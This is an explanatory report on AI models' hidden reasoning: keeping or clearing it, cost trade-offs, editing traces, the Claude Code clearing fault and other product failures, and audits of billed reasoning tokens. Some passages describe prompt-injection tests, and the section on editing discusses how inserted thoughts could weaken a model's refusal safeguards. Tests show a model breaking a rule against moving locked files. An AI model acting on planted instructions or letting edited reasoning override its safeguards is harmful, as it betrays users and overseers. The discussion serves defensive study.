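The gap was widest in customer service and narrowest in software repair. One plausible reason is that the model can reread the code of a half-finished repair, while its conclusions about a customer's case may exist only in its reasoning. The figures come from MiniMax, which built the model to work with its reasoning intact, so other models may lose less.

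Some models can perform worse when their earlier reasoning is discarded. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3 models by about 2–5% on a test of calling software functions over several turns. For OpenAI's models, a third-party guide, Agentpedia's *OpenAI Responses API*, gives a second-hand figure of a 5% gain on TAUBench, a customer-service test, with the interface that preserves reasoning. OpenAI warns that when GPT-6.2 loses access to its reasoning, its answers can get worse and it may use more tokens repeating earlier work.

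### When old reasoning gets in the way

Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, ran open-weight models from identical starting points with and without their earlier reasoning. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, dropping the reasoning lowered four models' share of fully correct answers by between 9 and 23 percentage points.

ScienceWorld, a text game set in a virtual laboratory, gave a different result. Four Qwen3 models finished about as many tasks with their earlier reasoning as without it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks without its earlier reasoning and only 3 with it, but part of that gap may come from the conversation format, which the researchers built themselves for gpt-oss.

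Discarding earlier reasoning may also help in conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four kinds of dialogue. When the model kept its earlier reasoning, its average score fell in social role-play, in emotional support and in persuading someone to donate money, and rose only in bargaining. The scores may have fallen because a plan for winning someone over doesn't always suit the person's next reply.

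In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) looked more closely at how old reasoning goes wrong. They gave a model some log files to archive and told it never to touch a locked one. Occasionally they sent it a message that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked, so the model had to work that out from the history. The model could see all the messages throughout.

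Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, and keeping the reasoning from earlier turns made almost no difference. In tasks twice as long, keeping earlier reasoning cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Seeing old notes led to more errors when the notes were out of date. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly written that a file was unlocked, then received a message about a change that locked it. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file 31 times with its old notes in view and 10 times without them. With both fresh reasoning and the old notes, it still moved the file 21 times.

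Old material can also hurt a model's performance when the task changes. Wisznia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a series of unrelated ScienceWorld tasks. It solved 30 of 96 new tasks when each began with a clean history, but 17 when it carried everything over, including its reasoning. Developers could therefore sensibly start by keeping reasoning within a task and clearing it between tasks, then test whether this works for their product.

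### Does dropping reasoning save money?

Dropping reasoning shortens the conversation, but it can make the next request more expensive because the server can't reuse its saved calculations for anything after the removed text.

Wisznia and colleagues work through a case in which a model receives a 16,000-token task, writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and then produces a 100-token action. The next request adds 500 tokens of input, and the model writes another 100 tokens.

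- If the server has saved its calculations for everything so far, keeping the reasoning means processing 600 tokens. Dropping it means processing 700, because the server has to redo the action. Dropping costs 15% more computing.
- If the server saves calculations only for the text it received and not for what the model wrote, keeping the reasoning means processing 2,700 tokens. That costs nearly four times as much as dropping it.

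In a long task, the reasoning also has a running cost, because every later token has more text to look back over. Where the server saves everything, the two costs balance after L* further tokens:

L* = (a ÷ r) × (P* + H + (a + 1) ÷ 2)

Here r is the length of the reasoning, a is the length of the answer or action that follows it, and H is the length of the conversation before the reasoning. P* is the conversation length at which looking back at earlier tokens takes as much computing as the rest of the work on a token. It depends on the model's design and is about 124,000 tokens for Qwen3.6-27B.

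If a model has 20,000 tokens of earlier conversation and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a seven-token answer, keeping the reasoning takes less computing than dropping it only if the conversation continues for fewer than about 500 more tokens. If the reasoning leads to a 4,000-token command instead, that limit rises to about 290,000 tokens. The formula behind these figures assumes that the model writes the same thing whether its reasoning is kept or dropped, which is often untrue. On ScienceWorld, dropping reasoning raised the total cost for three of the four Qwen3 models by 70–90%.

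Keeping only the latest five pieces of reasoning was the most expensive policy. It cost about four times as much as keeping all of them, because the server had to redo its calculations every time an old piece dropped out. Deleting each piece immediately cost about the same as keeping everything. Anthropic's option to keep the last few turns of reasoning creates a similar moving window, so it may raise costs in the same way.

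### Who decides what the model remembers

The provider sets the default for whether a model keeps its earlier reasoning, and defaults differ even among one company's models. Anthropic keeps reasoning from all earlier turns on Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the current turn's reasoning. Qwen3's standard software removes earlier reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps it only when tools are in use. A provider can also drop reasoning by mistake, as Anthropic did in its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026.

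Anthropic states that keeping old reasoning "has no negative effect on model performance". That may be true of Claude, but Anthropic also warns, in its advice on context editing, that irrelevant content weakens a model's focus. The results for gpt-oss and Qwen are a reason to test the claim. A developer can test it without reading the reasoning, by running the same jobs with the clearing option on and off.

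Clearing removes whole turns of reasoning, so the developer can't remove one bad assumption without also losing whatever the model got right in those turns.

### How editing works

A language model picks each token based on the text before it, and it has no separate record of which words it wrote and which a person typed. It therefore continues from an edited line as if it had written the line. Ronacher describes a program for running DeepSeek's model that relies on this to turn reasoning off, by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker before the model starts to reason.

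*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested how much inserting a single sentence into a model's reasoning affects its answer. In one example, a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas. The researchers began the model's reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas", and the model continued from there. Across 500 prompts with checkable instructions like this one, such insertions raised accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points on four open-weight models.

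The same method helped a model ignore instructions hidden in the material it was working on, such as a command in a document it had to summarise. R1-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, ignored 34.8% of these instructions with an ordinary prompt and 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt. With both the reminder and an inserted thought, it ignored 66.4%.

In a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, insertions at the start of the reasoning worked better than those in the middle or near the end. The researchers suspect that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has followed one line of reasoning for a while. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) addresses the same problem. Its method finds the first place where a model's reasoning breaks an instruction, for instance by starting in English when it should be in Chinese, and replaces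 a few words there. If the model's next word is still the one it originally wrote, the method extends the edit until the model continues differently. The researchers then train the model on the edits.

A program can also make the correction. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used ordinary algebra software to check a model's equations while it was writing out its working. When an equation was wrong, the system left it in place, deleted whatever the model had written after it, added a note giving the two values that should have matched, and let the model continue.

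On 2,700 mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models used 6–7% more tokens. Almost all the improvement came in answers where the checker had found a false equation. The checker can't find other kinds of error, so a model that misreads the question but calculates correctly will pass every check. People still have a role in catching such mistakes.

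### Correcting step two

Suppose a firm asks a model how much it owes on an overdue invoice for $12,000. The invoice charges 2% interest for each full month after the due date, and today is 1 July. The model reasons as follows:

1. The invoice is for $12,000, with interest of 2% a month.
2. The due date is smudged. I'll assume it is 1 March.
3. The payment is four months late.
4. Interest is 4 × 2% × $12,000 = $960, so the total is $12,960.

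The accountant knows that the due date was 1 May. With an open-weight model, they can change the date in step two, delete steps three and four, and let the model continue from reasoning that no longer mentions March. It should now find that the payment is two months late, the interest is $480 and the total is $12,480.

The deletion is as important as the correction. If the accountant changed only the date, the reasoning would contain a due date of 1 May followed by a statement that the payment was four months late, and the model might repeat $12,960. Mouseli and Moayedi saw something similar with their locked files. When they changed only the statements about whether a file was locked, the model's decision to move the file changed in just one case, but its decisions usually followed the new trace when they replaced the whole thing.

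Alternatively, the accountant could send a message saying that the due date was 1 May. A good model would almost certainly get a sum this simple right. But the conversation would contain both dates and both lines of reasoning, and on harder problems a model may admit its mistake and then make it again. The accountant could also correct the date in the original question and start over. That avoids the clutter and works with any provider, but three hours into a task it throws away a lot of good work.

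In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared editing a model's written working with sending it messages. In their system, a user edits the working as if it were a document with tracked changes. The software highlights the correction and removes most of what came after it. It also masks the numbers in the parts the user didn't edit, so that the model doesn't just copy them. Another model turns the result into a new prompt. The table shows the share of problems for which the main model got both the method and the answer right.

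| | No correction | After one message | After one edit | After up to four messages | After up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science and mathematics | 54.2% | 65.2% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| Chinese university entrance questions | 68.0% | 80.8% | 87.0% | 88.9% | 93.4% |

Editing had a clear lead after one correction and a smaller one after four. It helped the smallest model tested much less, adding about one point after the first correction. In most of the tests, a program with access to the correct solutions played the user, which is a generous assumption because a real user may not know which step is wrong.

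Outsiders can't rewrite the reasoning of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or Claude 3.7 in place, but the method also worked with these models because the edited working was sent back as an ordinary prompt. Customers of closed models can therefore get part of the benefit when the model shows its working in the answer, but not from reasoning they can't see.

Even people who can see the reasoning need a practical way to find the faulty step. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) turns a long trace into a tree whose branches users can edit. In a study, 16 participants felt more in control and more aware of the model's assumptions than they did with a plain editable version. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) breaks the reasoning into self-contained steps, so that a user can comment on one and the model can reuse the correct steps before it. *Co-CoT* (2025) proposes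 a simpler design: the model lists its steps and asks whether the user wants to change any before it answers. With that design, the accountant would have seen the assumption about March before the model calculated anything.

### Should users be allowed to edit?

Editing a model's reasoning is effective because models rely on reasoning that appears to be their own, and it is risky for the same reason. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a situation in which a file was unlocked, although the conversation showed that the file was locked. The model moved the file in 43 of 114 cases, but never did so when it used its own reasoning.

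A person could use the same weakness to bypass a model's safeguards. In the tests of inserted thoughts, one sentence made models much more likely to refuse harmful requests, and a different sentence could plausibly make them less likely to refuse. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* recommends that providers weigh this danger before they let the public insert thoughts. Recent Claude models no longer support prefill, which removes one way to write part of the model's output for it.

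Users can also introduce errors by honest mistake. Zhou and colleagues warn that if someone "corrects" a step that was right, the model may accept the error and build a justification for it. For example, an accountant who misremembers a due date and changes it in the model's reasoning could get a wrong total, which the model states confidently.

The other objection is that edited reasoning is unreliable evidence. If the firm later disputes the interest, an auditor may want to know why the model first gave $12,960, but the edited trace reads as though the model had used the right date from the start. Anyone who can edit reasoning can also make a bad decision look careful, or make a model seem to have said something outrageous. That is a good reason to keep the original, but not to forbid an edited version. Zhou and colleagues' software already records every insertion and deletion, and a provider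 could keep its own sealed copy of the original.

Anyone running an open-weight model can already edit its reasoning, so a provider that forbids editing on a small, old model prevents very little harm. People with bad intentions can download something as good. Forbidding editing may prevent more harm with the newest closed models, because someone who used it to bypass their safeguards might get help that no open-weight model could give. A provider could still allow editing and run its usual safety checks on the edited reasoning and the new answer, or offer editing only to customers it knows, but neither would prevent all misuse.

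A provider could also offer limited editing, letting a user mark a step as wrong, delete everything after it and add a correction under the user's own name. The algebra checker worked in much the same way and left the mistake on the record, but its notes imitated the model's voice. That imitation may be unnecessary, since in the work on inserted thoughts, addressing the model as "you" instead of writing as "I" hardly changed the results on the safety test.

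## How do products fail when they depend on state only the provider can read?

Some products stop with an error when a model's earlier reasoning goes missing. Others keep running but produce worse results, which is harder to fix because the developer can't read the reasoning to see what is missing. Even Anthropic, a provider, took 15 days in spring 2026 to fix a fault of this kind in its own programming tool, Claude Code.

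### How Claude Code lost its reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic's servers save their calculations for a conversation but delete them after a period of inactivity. A programmer who comes back from a long lunch therefore has to wait while the server reprocesses the whole conversation, which also uses more of their allowance.

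On 26 March 2026, Anthropic tried to make that return quicker. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude Code was meant to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. The saved calculations were gone by then anyway, and a shorter conversation would cost less to process. Claude Code was then supposed to go back to sending all the reasoning. Instead, it had the API clear old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, using the same clear_thinking_20251015 setting that Anthropic offers to developers.

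Suppose Claude is moving a shop's payment code into a new file. Before lunch, it realizes it must keep one old function because the refunds page still uses it, but it records this only in its reasoning. A few turns after lunch, Claude can see that the function is still there but not why, and may delete it. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, that message starts a new turn, and Claude loses even its reasoning about the current task.

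Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Hongkiat's *Claude Code Is Getting Worse, So Say These Users* (2026) describes other complaints from early April, including messier output and usage limits that ran out faster. Anthropic believes the fault also explains why the limits ran out faster, because Claude Code was removing more reasoning on every turn and the server had to keep redoing its saved calculations. The change that introduced the fault was meant to make sessions cheaper to resume, but it probably made them more expensive.

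### Why the fault was hard to find

Anthropic had made two other changes that also made Claude Code worse, and the dates overlapped.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude reasoned less, unless the user raised the setting |
| Faulty clearing | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude lost reasoning it had already done |
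| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Claude had to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more |

For nearly two weeks, programmers who got a bad result from Claude couldn't tell whether it had reasoned too little or had lost its reasoning. The fault that cleared Claude's reasoning can't have caused the complaints Anthropic began investigating in early March, because it didn't exist yet. Anthropic found that the instruction to be brief lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%, but it published no figure for the damage from lost reasoning.

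The fault affected only sessions that had gone idle. It got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

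Users had less information. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, said a separate change hid Claude's reasoning from the screen because most people didn't look at it, and that this had no effect on the reasoning. But anyone who did look had lost one way to notice Claude working out the same thing twice. Their saved conversations might not have helped either, because the clearing setting doesn't change the local copy, where a programmer could have found every encrypted block still in place.

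Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that those problems came from the software around the models.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as customers. It also promised longer trials, more tests and a gradual release for changes that might make Claude less capable. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't, so the company is giving the reviewer access to more code. On 23 April it reset every subscriber's usage limits.

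Users cannot learn from any of this when Claude Code discards reasoning. Developers who use the API directly can find out, because each response lists what the server has cleared. A sample response in Anthropic's documentation lists three cleared turns of reasoning, totaling 15,000 tokens. Claude Code could show its users this information in one line.

### Reasoning sent to the wrong account

LiteLLM is software that passes a company's requests to AI providers. It can spread them over several accounts so that the company doesn't reach the limit on any one of them. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how spreading requests this way went wrong with OpenAI's models in February 2026.

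A company's first request might go to an account in Microsoft's East US region, which returned an answer and an encrypted block. If the follow-up request, which included the block, went to an account in West Europe, that account couldn't decrypt it, and the error message ended with "Encrypted content organization_id did not match the target organization." First requests always worked, so a short test would not have revealed the problem.

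The more accounts a company had, the more often its requests failed. If LiteLLM picks one of N accounts at random, a follow-up reaches the right one with probability 1/N, so half of follow-ups fail with two accounts and three quarters fail with four. With two accounts, a task that needs five follow-ups has a 1 in 32 chance of finishing without an error.

LiteLLM could already keep all of a user's requests on one account, but that defeated the purpose of having several. It could also use the previous response's ID to find the right account, but some programs, including OpenAI's Codex, didn't send one. The engineers had LiteLLM label each encrypted block with the account that produced it. When the block comes back, LiteLLM reads the label, removes it and sends the request to that account. It doesn't need to read the reasoning, and it can still spread all other requests across the accounts.

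The first version of the repair missed responses that arrive in fragments, which is how Codex receives them, and the engineers fixed that on 3 March. If the account that can read the block is out of service, LiteLLM still falls back on other accounts, which can't read it.

Mismatches can also happen when developers do nothing wrong. On 23 January 2026, Claude began rejecting reasoning blocks when developers mixed requests to Anthropic's API with requests through Amazon's or Google's cloud, although each platform worked by itself. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records a fix within two and a half hours of the company identifying the problem. But blocks from an eight-hour period could still cause errors if a developer later sent them to a different platform, so some saved conversations stayed broken after the service recovered.

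LiteLLM's customers knew they had a problem because their requests failed. OpenAI now drops the reasoning instead of rejecting the request, so the same mistake could make a product worse without returning an error.

### Missing signatures in Gemini 3

Google made the opposite change. Gemini 2.5 accepted requests without thought signatures, Google's name for its encrypted blocks, though its answers could be worse. Gemini 3 rejected any request that lacked one in the middle of a tool call, as Helix found when adding support for signatures to its own software. Programs that had worked without signatures on Gemini 2.5 therefore stopped working.

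Some of these products used an interface that Google had designed to match OpenAI's. Their developers expected OpenAI's fields, but the thought signature arrived in an extra one. In *OpenAI API compatibility broken due to thought_signature on `gemini-3-pro-preview`*, a thread on Google's forum, the developer who had raised the problem solved it by sending that field back. Another participant pointed out that the field was beside the text in an ordinary reply but inside the tool call when the model used a tool.

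The same error appeared in the forum software Discourse, according to *Google gemini-3-api helper API response error*. It also occurred in the code editor Zed when the editor sent back the result of the first tool call, according to *Thought Signatures Implementation for Gemini 3 Models*, a technical note in Zed's code.

Intermediaries caused further problems. The developer in *Gemini 3 "Thought signature is not valid"* was using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and couldn't find the signature in any part of the response. Google's dummy value, which should skip the check, didn't work through OpenRouter. The product now switches to Claude whenever the error appears, which makes it slower.

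In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer reported that Google's own kit for building AI agents appeared to strip out signatures when it saved a conversation to a database. The program crashed when it loaded the conversation again. Asking Google not to return summaries didn't help, because Gemini still needed the signature.

These individual reports don't show how common the problem was, but they come from unrelated products and describe much the same mistake. The software kept the fields it recognised and discarded the rest, which is usually a reasonable way to write software. In *400 Invalid Argument with thought_signature on text parts*, one developer explained that the product's message format had nowhere to put information specific to one provider.

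A participant in the compatibility thread thought Google shouldn't reject these requests at all, since a service that keeps no record of a conversation shouldn't demand its own data back. That seems partly right, but developers could see from the strict check's error what was missing and where, which Claude Code's users waited weeks to learn. Developers who use a dummy signature to get rid of the error may still get worse results, because Google warns that skipping the check makes the model perform worse.

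### How failures show and what developers can do

These incidents suggest four kinds of failure, though one fault can cause several of them.

| Failure | How it shows | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Software loses the reasoning in storage | Often an error when the conversation resumes | Save each response whole, and test reloading it during a tool call |
| The account or model doesn't match | An error, or an answer that ignores earlier reasoning | Record where each block came from, and log any that the provider drops |
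| The provider deletes the reasoning | A "not found" error, or a note in the response | Keep a copy from the start, and log what the server clears |
| Quality falls without an error | Repeated work, higher bills, less reuse of saved calculations | Track these figures for each job, and compare them after every update |

Programs often tidy up a response when they save it instead of keeping it whole. Anthropic reports that one error about changed reasoning usually comes from code that drops redacted blocks or rebuilds Claude's message instead of returning the original. Saving only a reference to the reasoning also fails unless the provider has kept the reasoning itself. A developer in *Requests API does not support manual context management?* sent OpenAI the ID of an earlier piece of reasoning and learned that the company had never stored it.

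Sometimes the developer's copy is intact, but another company's software ignores it. The programming editor Cursor lets people use their own OpenAI account. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed in BYOK* acknowledged that Cursor might not use encrypted reasoning even when the user's system returned it correctly, and gave no date for a fix.

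A service like OpenRouter can also make failures unpredictable. It may send a request for Claude Fable 5.1 to any of several cloud platforms, and only some of them enforce Anthropic's rule against changing earlier messages. Code that edits the conversation can therefore work on one request and fail on the next. OpenRouter suggests running a test session in which the API drops any mismatched reasoning instead of returning an error, then checking the list of dropped blocks. This test is also useful for people who use the API directly, because it exposes mistakes before they affect customers.

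Developers can't always keep their own copy of the reasoning from the start. Some of OpenAI's cheaper background processing requires OpenAI to store the response, and a developer in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* found that the company wouldn't release the encrypted reasoning for stored responses. The developer could no longer move a conversation to another project, or resume it after 30 days, with the reasoning intact. In that case, developers can only save the important conclusions in ordinary text.

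When a product fails without an error, the bill may be the best evidence. A developer can't read the reasoning but can see how much of each conversation the server is reusing. If reuse falls, a diagnostic tool described in Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* can compare two requests and show where they diverged. A drop in reuse that began after an idle hour and never recovered would have been a strong clue to the Claude Code fault.

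### What survives a move to another provider

Developers may want to change provider because a rival's model is better or cheaper, or because their own provider is down. They can take most of a conversation with them.

| What the developer has | At the new provider |
|---|---|
| Messages and answers | Usable, after reformatting |
| Tool calls and their results | Usable, though Gemini 3 needs a dummy signature for calls in the current turn |
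| Reasoning summary | Usable as ordinary text |
| Raw trace, from DeepSeek or an open-weight model | Usable as ordinary text |
| Encrypted reasoning block | Unusable |
| Readable summary of the conversation | Usable |
| Encrypted compaction item | Unusable |

Losing an encrypted compaction item can be the most serious loss, because the item may have replaced the conversation it summarizes. Suppose a travel company uses OpenAI's compaction on a long chat about a trip to Kyoto. The customer mentioned a shellfish allergy early on, and it is now recorded only in the encrypted item. If the company moves the chat to Gemini, which can't read that item, the new model receives the recent messages about restaurants but no information about the allergy.

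The company can avoid this by keeping the original messages. OpenAI tells developers that they may drop everything before the latest compaction item from their requests to keep them small. But if a developer also deletes those messages from their own database, they will have no readable record of the first hour.

Switching providers temporarily does less harm. If Claude is unavailable for one turn, a developer can have another company's model answer, add its reply to the end of the conversation and return to Claude. Anthropic still accepts Claude's earlier reasoning, as long as the developer has kept it and changed nothing before it.

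A customer can lose access to a model's earlier reasoning even without changing models. Anthropic ties Fable 5.2's reasoning to the account, so a company that moves from Anthropic's API to Amazon's cloud may lose it. A freelancer who switches from a client's account to their own during a Claude Code session has the same problem. Anthropic warns that the next response after the switch will be slower and use more tokens.

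How much this ties customers to a provider depends on how long their conversations last. A shop with a chatbot can let today's chats finish and start tomorrow's with another provider, losing almost nothing. A company can lose more if its agents have worked on one program for weeks, or its assistant has served the same customer for a year. Even then, a new model can often work out the lost conclusions again from the messages and files, which may well take less effort than rewriting prompts and tests for that model. The serious risk is losing information that existed only in encrypted form, and a developer may not discover the loss until after the move.

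### Which remedies help

The most reliable precaution is to have the model write down its decisions in plain text as it works. In the payment example, a one-line note in a file would have been enough: "Keep the old function; the refunds page uses it." The note would have survived both the Claude Code fault and a move to another company. Anthropic offers a memory tool for this, and Claude gets a warning to save what matters when the server is about to clear old material from the conversation.

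A model may leave out of its notes a fact that later matters, and it can follow an old note after the situation has changed, as Qwen3-8B did with its locked files. But people can at least read the notes and correct them.

A readable summary does a similar job for a whole conversation. In its standard instructions, Anthropic asks Claude to record what it has finished, what it decided and why, and which approaches failed. Recording the failures saves a lot of repeated work. But Anthropic advises against relying on summaries for tasks that require precise recall of early details or tracking the exact state of many things at once, so an accountant reconciling 300 invoices should keep the figures in a spreadsheet.

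On recent Claude models, developers who write their own summaries lose the reasoning in any recent turns they keep. According to Anthropic's comparison of the options, its newer on-demand compaction can preserve both the turns and their reasoning. Developers therefore get better continuity if they let Anthropic write the summary, but this makes them somewhat more dependent on the company.

Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, can warn a model to save notes before the software compacts a conversation. By default, it gives this warning before an ordinary summary but not before a provider's own compaction, when a readable backup would be most useful. Users who want that backup have to turn the warning on themselves.

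Open Responses, an open-source format based on OpenAI's, addresses a different part of the problem by letting a program talk to several providers in the same way. Its *Specification* defines three optional reasoning fields, for the raw trace, an encrypted block and a summary. InfoQ (2026) says this gives developers visibility while letting providers control disclosure. A provider can fill in only the encrypted field and still follow the format, and each provider chooses its own encryption.

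A shared format won't let Google's servers read OpenAI's reasoning. It could still have prevented many of the Gemini errors, because software built for the format would have saved the encrypted field. The format doesn't yet support open reasoning as well as encrypted reasoning. In the January version of its specification, Open Responses (2026), the field for raw reasoning accepts only an empty value when a developer sends reasoning back.

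A proposal for Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting code editors to AI agents, includes a field for an unencrypted summary that the user can see after compaction. The summary should faithfully represent what the agent has kept. The field is optional, so the proposal will help only if the companies that make agents fill it in.

Developers who use open-weight models can read the reasoning themselves. They can still lose it by accident, as many users of MiniMax's M2 did, but if they suspect this, they can check the saved conversation.

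## What do users pay for and risk in reasoning they cannot read?

Customers pay for every token of reasoning at the same rate as for the answer, and have to trust the provider's count. Researchers have shown that a provider could overstate this count without getting caught, but they haven't shown that any leading provider does. The privacy risk is better documented. Encrypted reasoning can contain passwords and personal details that the person storing it can't find.

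### What goes into one bill

Anthropic charges for all of Claude's reasoning as output but not for writing the summary, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. Suppose an accountant's software sends Claude Fable 5.2 a 2,000-token question about an invoice. Claude writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and a 600-token answer, and the accountant sees the reasoning as a 400-token summary. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

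| Item | Tokens | Can the accountant read it? | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2,000 | Yes | 1.6 cents |
| Reasoning | 6,000 | No | 24 cents |
| Summary | 400 | Yes | Free |
| Answer | 600 | Yes | 2.4 cents |
| Total | | | 28 cents |

If Anthropic charged only for the text the accountant can read, including the summary at the output rate, the total would be 5.6 cents. That doesn't make the real bill unfair, because the reasoning takes computing and the answer would probably be worse without it.

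The accountant may pay for the same reasoning again, because Fable 5.2 keeps it for the next turn and Anthropic then charges for it as input. At the full rate, 6,000 tokens add 4.8 cents. Once the server has saved its calculations for that part of the conversation, the charge falls to about a tenth of a cent per turn.

Each response from Anthropic's API includes the number of tokens used for reasoning. In an example from its guide, reasoning takes up 312 of 348 output tokens. This helps developers see how much of their spending is for reasoning, but the count is the provider's own.

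Developers can limit what they spend on reasoning, though only roughly. Anthropic's max_tokens setting strictly limits the reasoning and the answer combined. If the accountant's software had set it at 4,000, Claude would have stopped partway through its reasoning, and the accountant would have paid 16 cents for output without getting an answer. In a job that uses tools, the limit applies to each request, so it doesn't cap the cost of the whole turn. Lowering the effort setting makes Claude reason less but doesn't guarantee a specific number of tokens.

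### How much of the output is hidden

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, compared the length of reasoning and answers from four OpenAI models. For each token of answer, o3 and o4-mini produced about 25 tokens of reasoning, o1 about 39 and o3-mini about 46. At those ratios, at least 96% of the output customers paid for was hidden. Their general claim is only that the hidden share is often above 90%. These are older models, and the share depends heavily on the task. In Google's sample response, it was a little under two thirds.

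When much of the output is hidden, even a modest overstatement of its length can be expensive. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The run used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, more than 60% of which paid for hidden reasoning. Overstating the hidden tokens by 30% could have cost the customer over $12,000.

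People who use a product built on these models may not get a token count. In 2025, Manus, a company that sells AI agents, charged $19 a month for 1,900 credits. Sun and colleagues reported that this was enough for two or three complex tasks, and found that users of such services can rarely work out what a single task costs.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that charging by the token gives a provider a reason to overstate the count. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, so a dishonest provider could report a split with more tokens than the one the model used. The paper proposes charging by the character instead. Customers could check that count for an answer, but not for reasoning they never see.

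### Two proposed audits

A research group at the University of Maryland has proposed two ways to check the count without publishing the reasoning. The first, described by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *CoIn*, relies on an outside auditor. For the accountant's question, it would work roughly like this:

1. The provider divides the 6,000 tokens of reasoning into 24 blocks of up to 256 tokens.
2. It calculates a fingerprint for each token, which is a list of numbers representing the meaning of the token and of the block around it. The auditor chooses the software for this, so that the provider can't tamper with it.
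3. The provider hashes all the fingerprints, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. It sends that value to the auditor. Changing any token now would change the value.
4. If the accountant doubts the bill, the auditor requests a random sample, by default about a tenth of the tokens in about seven of the blocks. The provider sends their fingerprints and enough of the other hashes to recalculate the final value. If the result matches, the tokens belong to the set the provider committed to.
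5. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the sample fails, the auditor tests more blocks. The provider fails the audit only if it runs out of blocks without passing.

The hashes expose a provider that bills for more tokens than it generated, because it has no tokens to back up the extra charge. The neural networks are meant to detect a provider that pads the reasoning with junk.

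In tests on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of cases on average when fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one. That much padding would raise the accountant's charge for reasoning from 24 cents to 96. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, CoIn detected 40.1% of cases. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider also gains less from so little padding, though small gains add up over millions of requests.

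CoIn can also wrongly flag an honest provider. Real reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the answer, and the network that compares blocks with answers rejected about 12% of genuine blocks. The provider gets further chances to pass when more blocks are tested. If it still fails, it has to show the user the original reasoning, which a company worried about distillation would be reluctant to do. Even a successful audit reveals some of the reasoning. Using only what an audit would expose, the researchers reconstructed the gist of blocks from 100 mathematics samples, though not the wording.

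Wang and colleagues' method, PALACE, estimates how much reasoning a question should have taken, without needing the hidden reasoning during an audit. The provider first releases a sample of questions with its model's full reasoning and answers. The auditor uses these to train a small language model to predict the length of the reasoning from the question and answer alone. The small model has separate versions for mathematics, programming, medicine and general questions, and a sorting program picks the right one. The auditor then compares the predicted length with the length billed. One mismatch proves little, since a model may reason at length on one attempt and briefly on the next, but it would be suspicious if the total billed were much higher than the total predicted.

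Wang and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it came within 33% of the true length. By that generous standard, the best versions of PALACE got 88% right for general questions, 65% for programming, 64% for mathematics and 60% for medicine. For the accountant's 6,000 tokens, any estimate between about 4,000 and 8,000 would count as correct, so PALACE couldn't reliably expose a 20% overcharge on that one bill. It does better over many requests because some errors cancel out. One version's totals were off by 5% to 17%, depending on the field.

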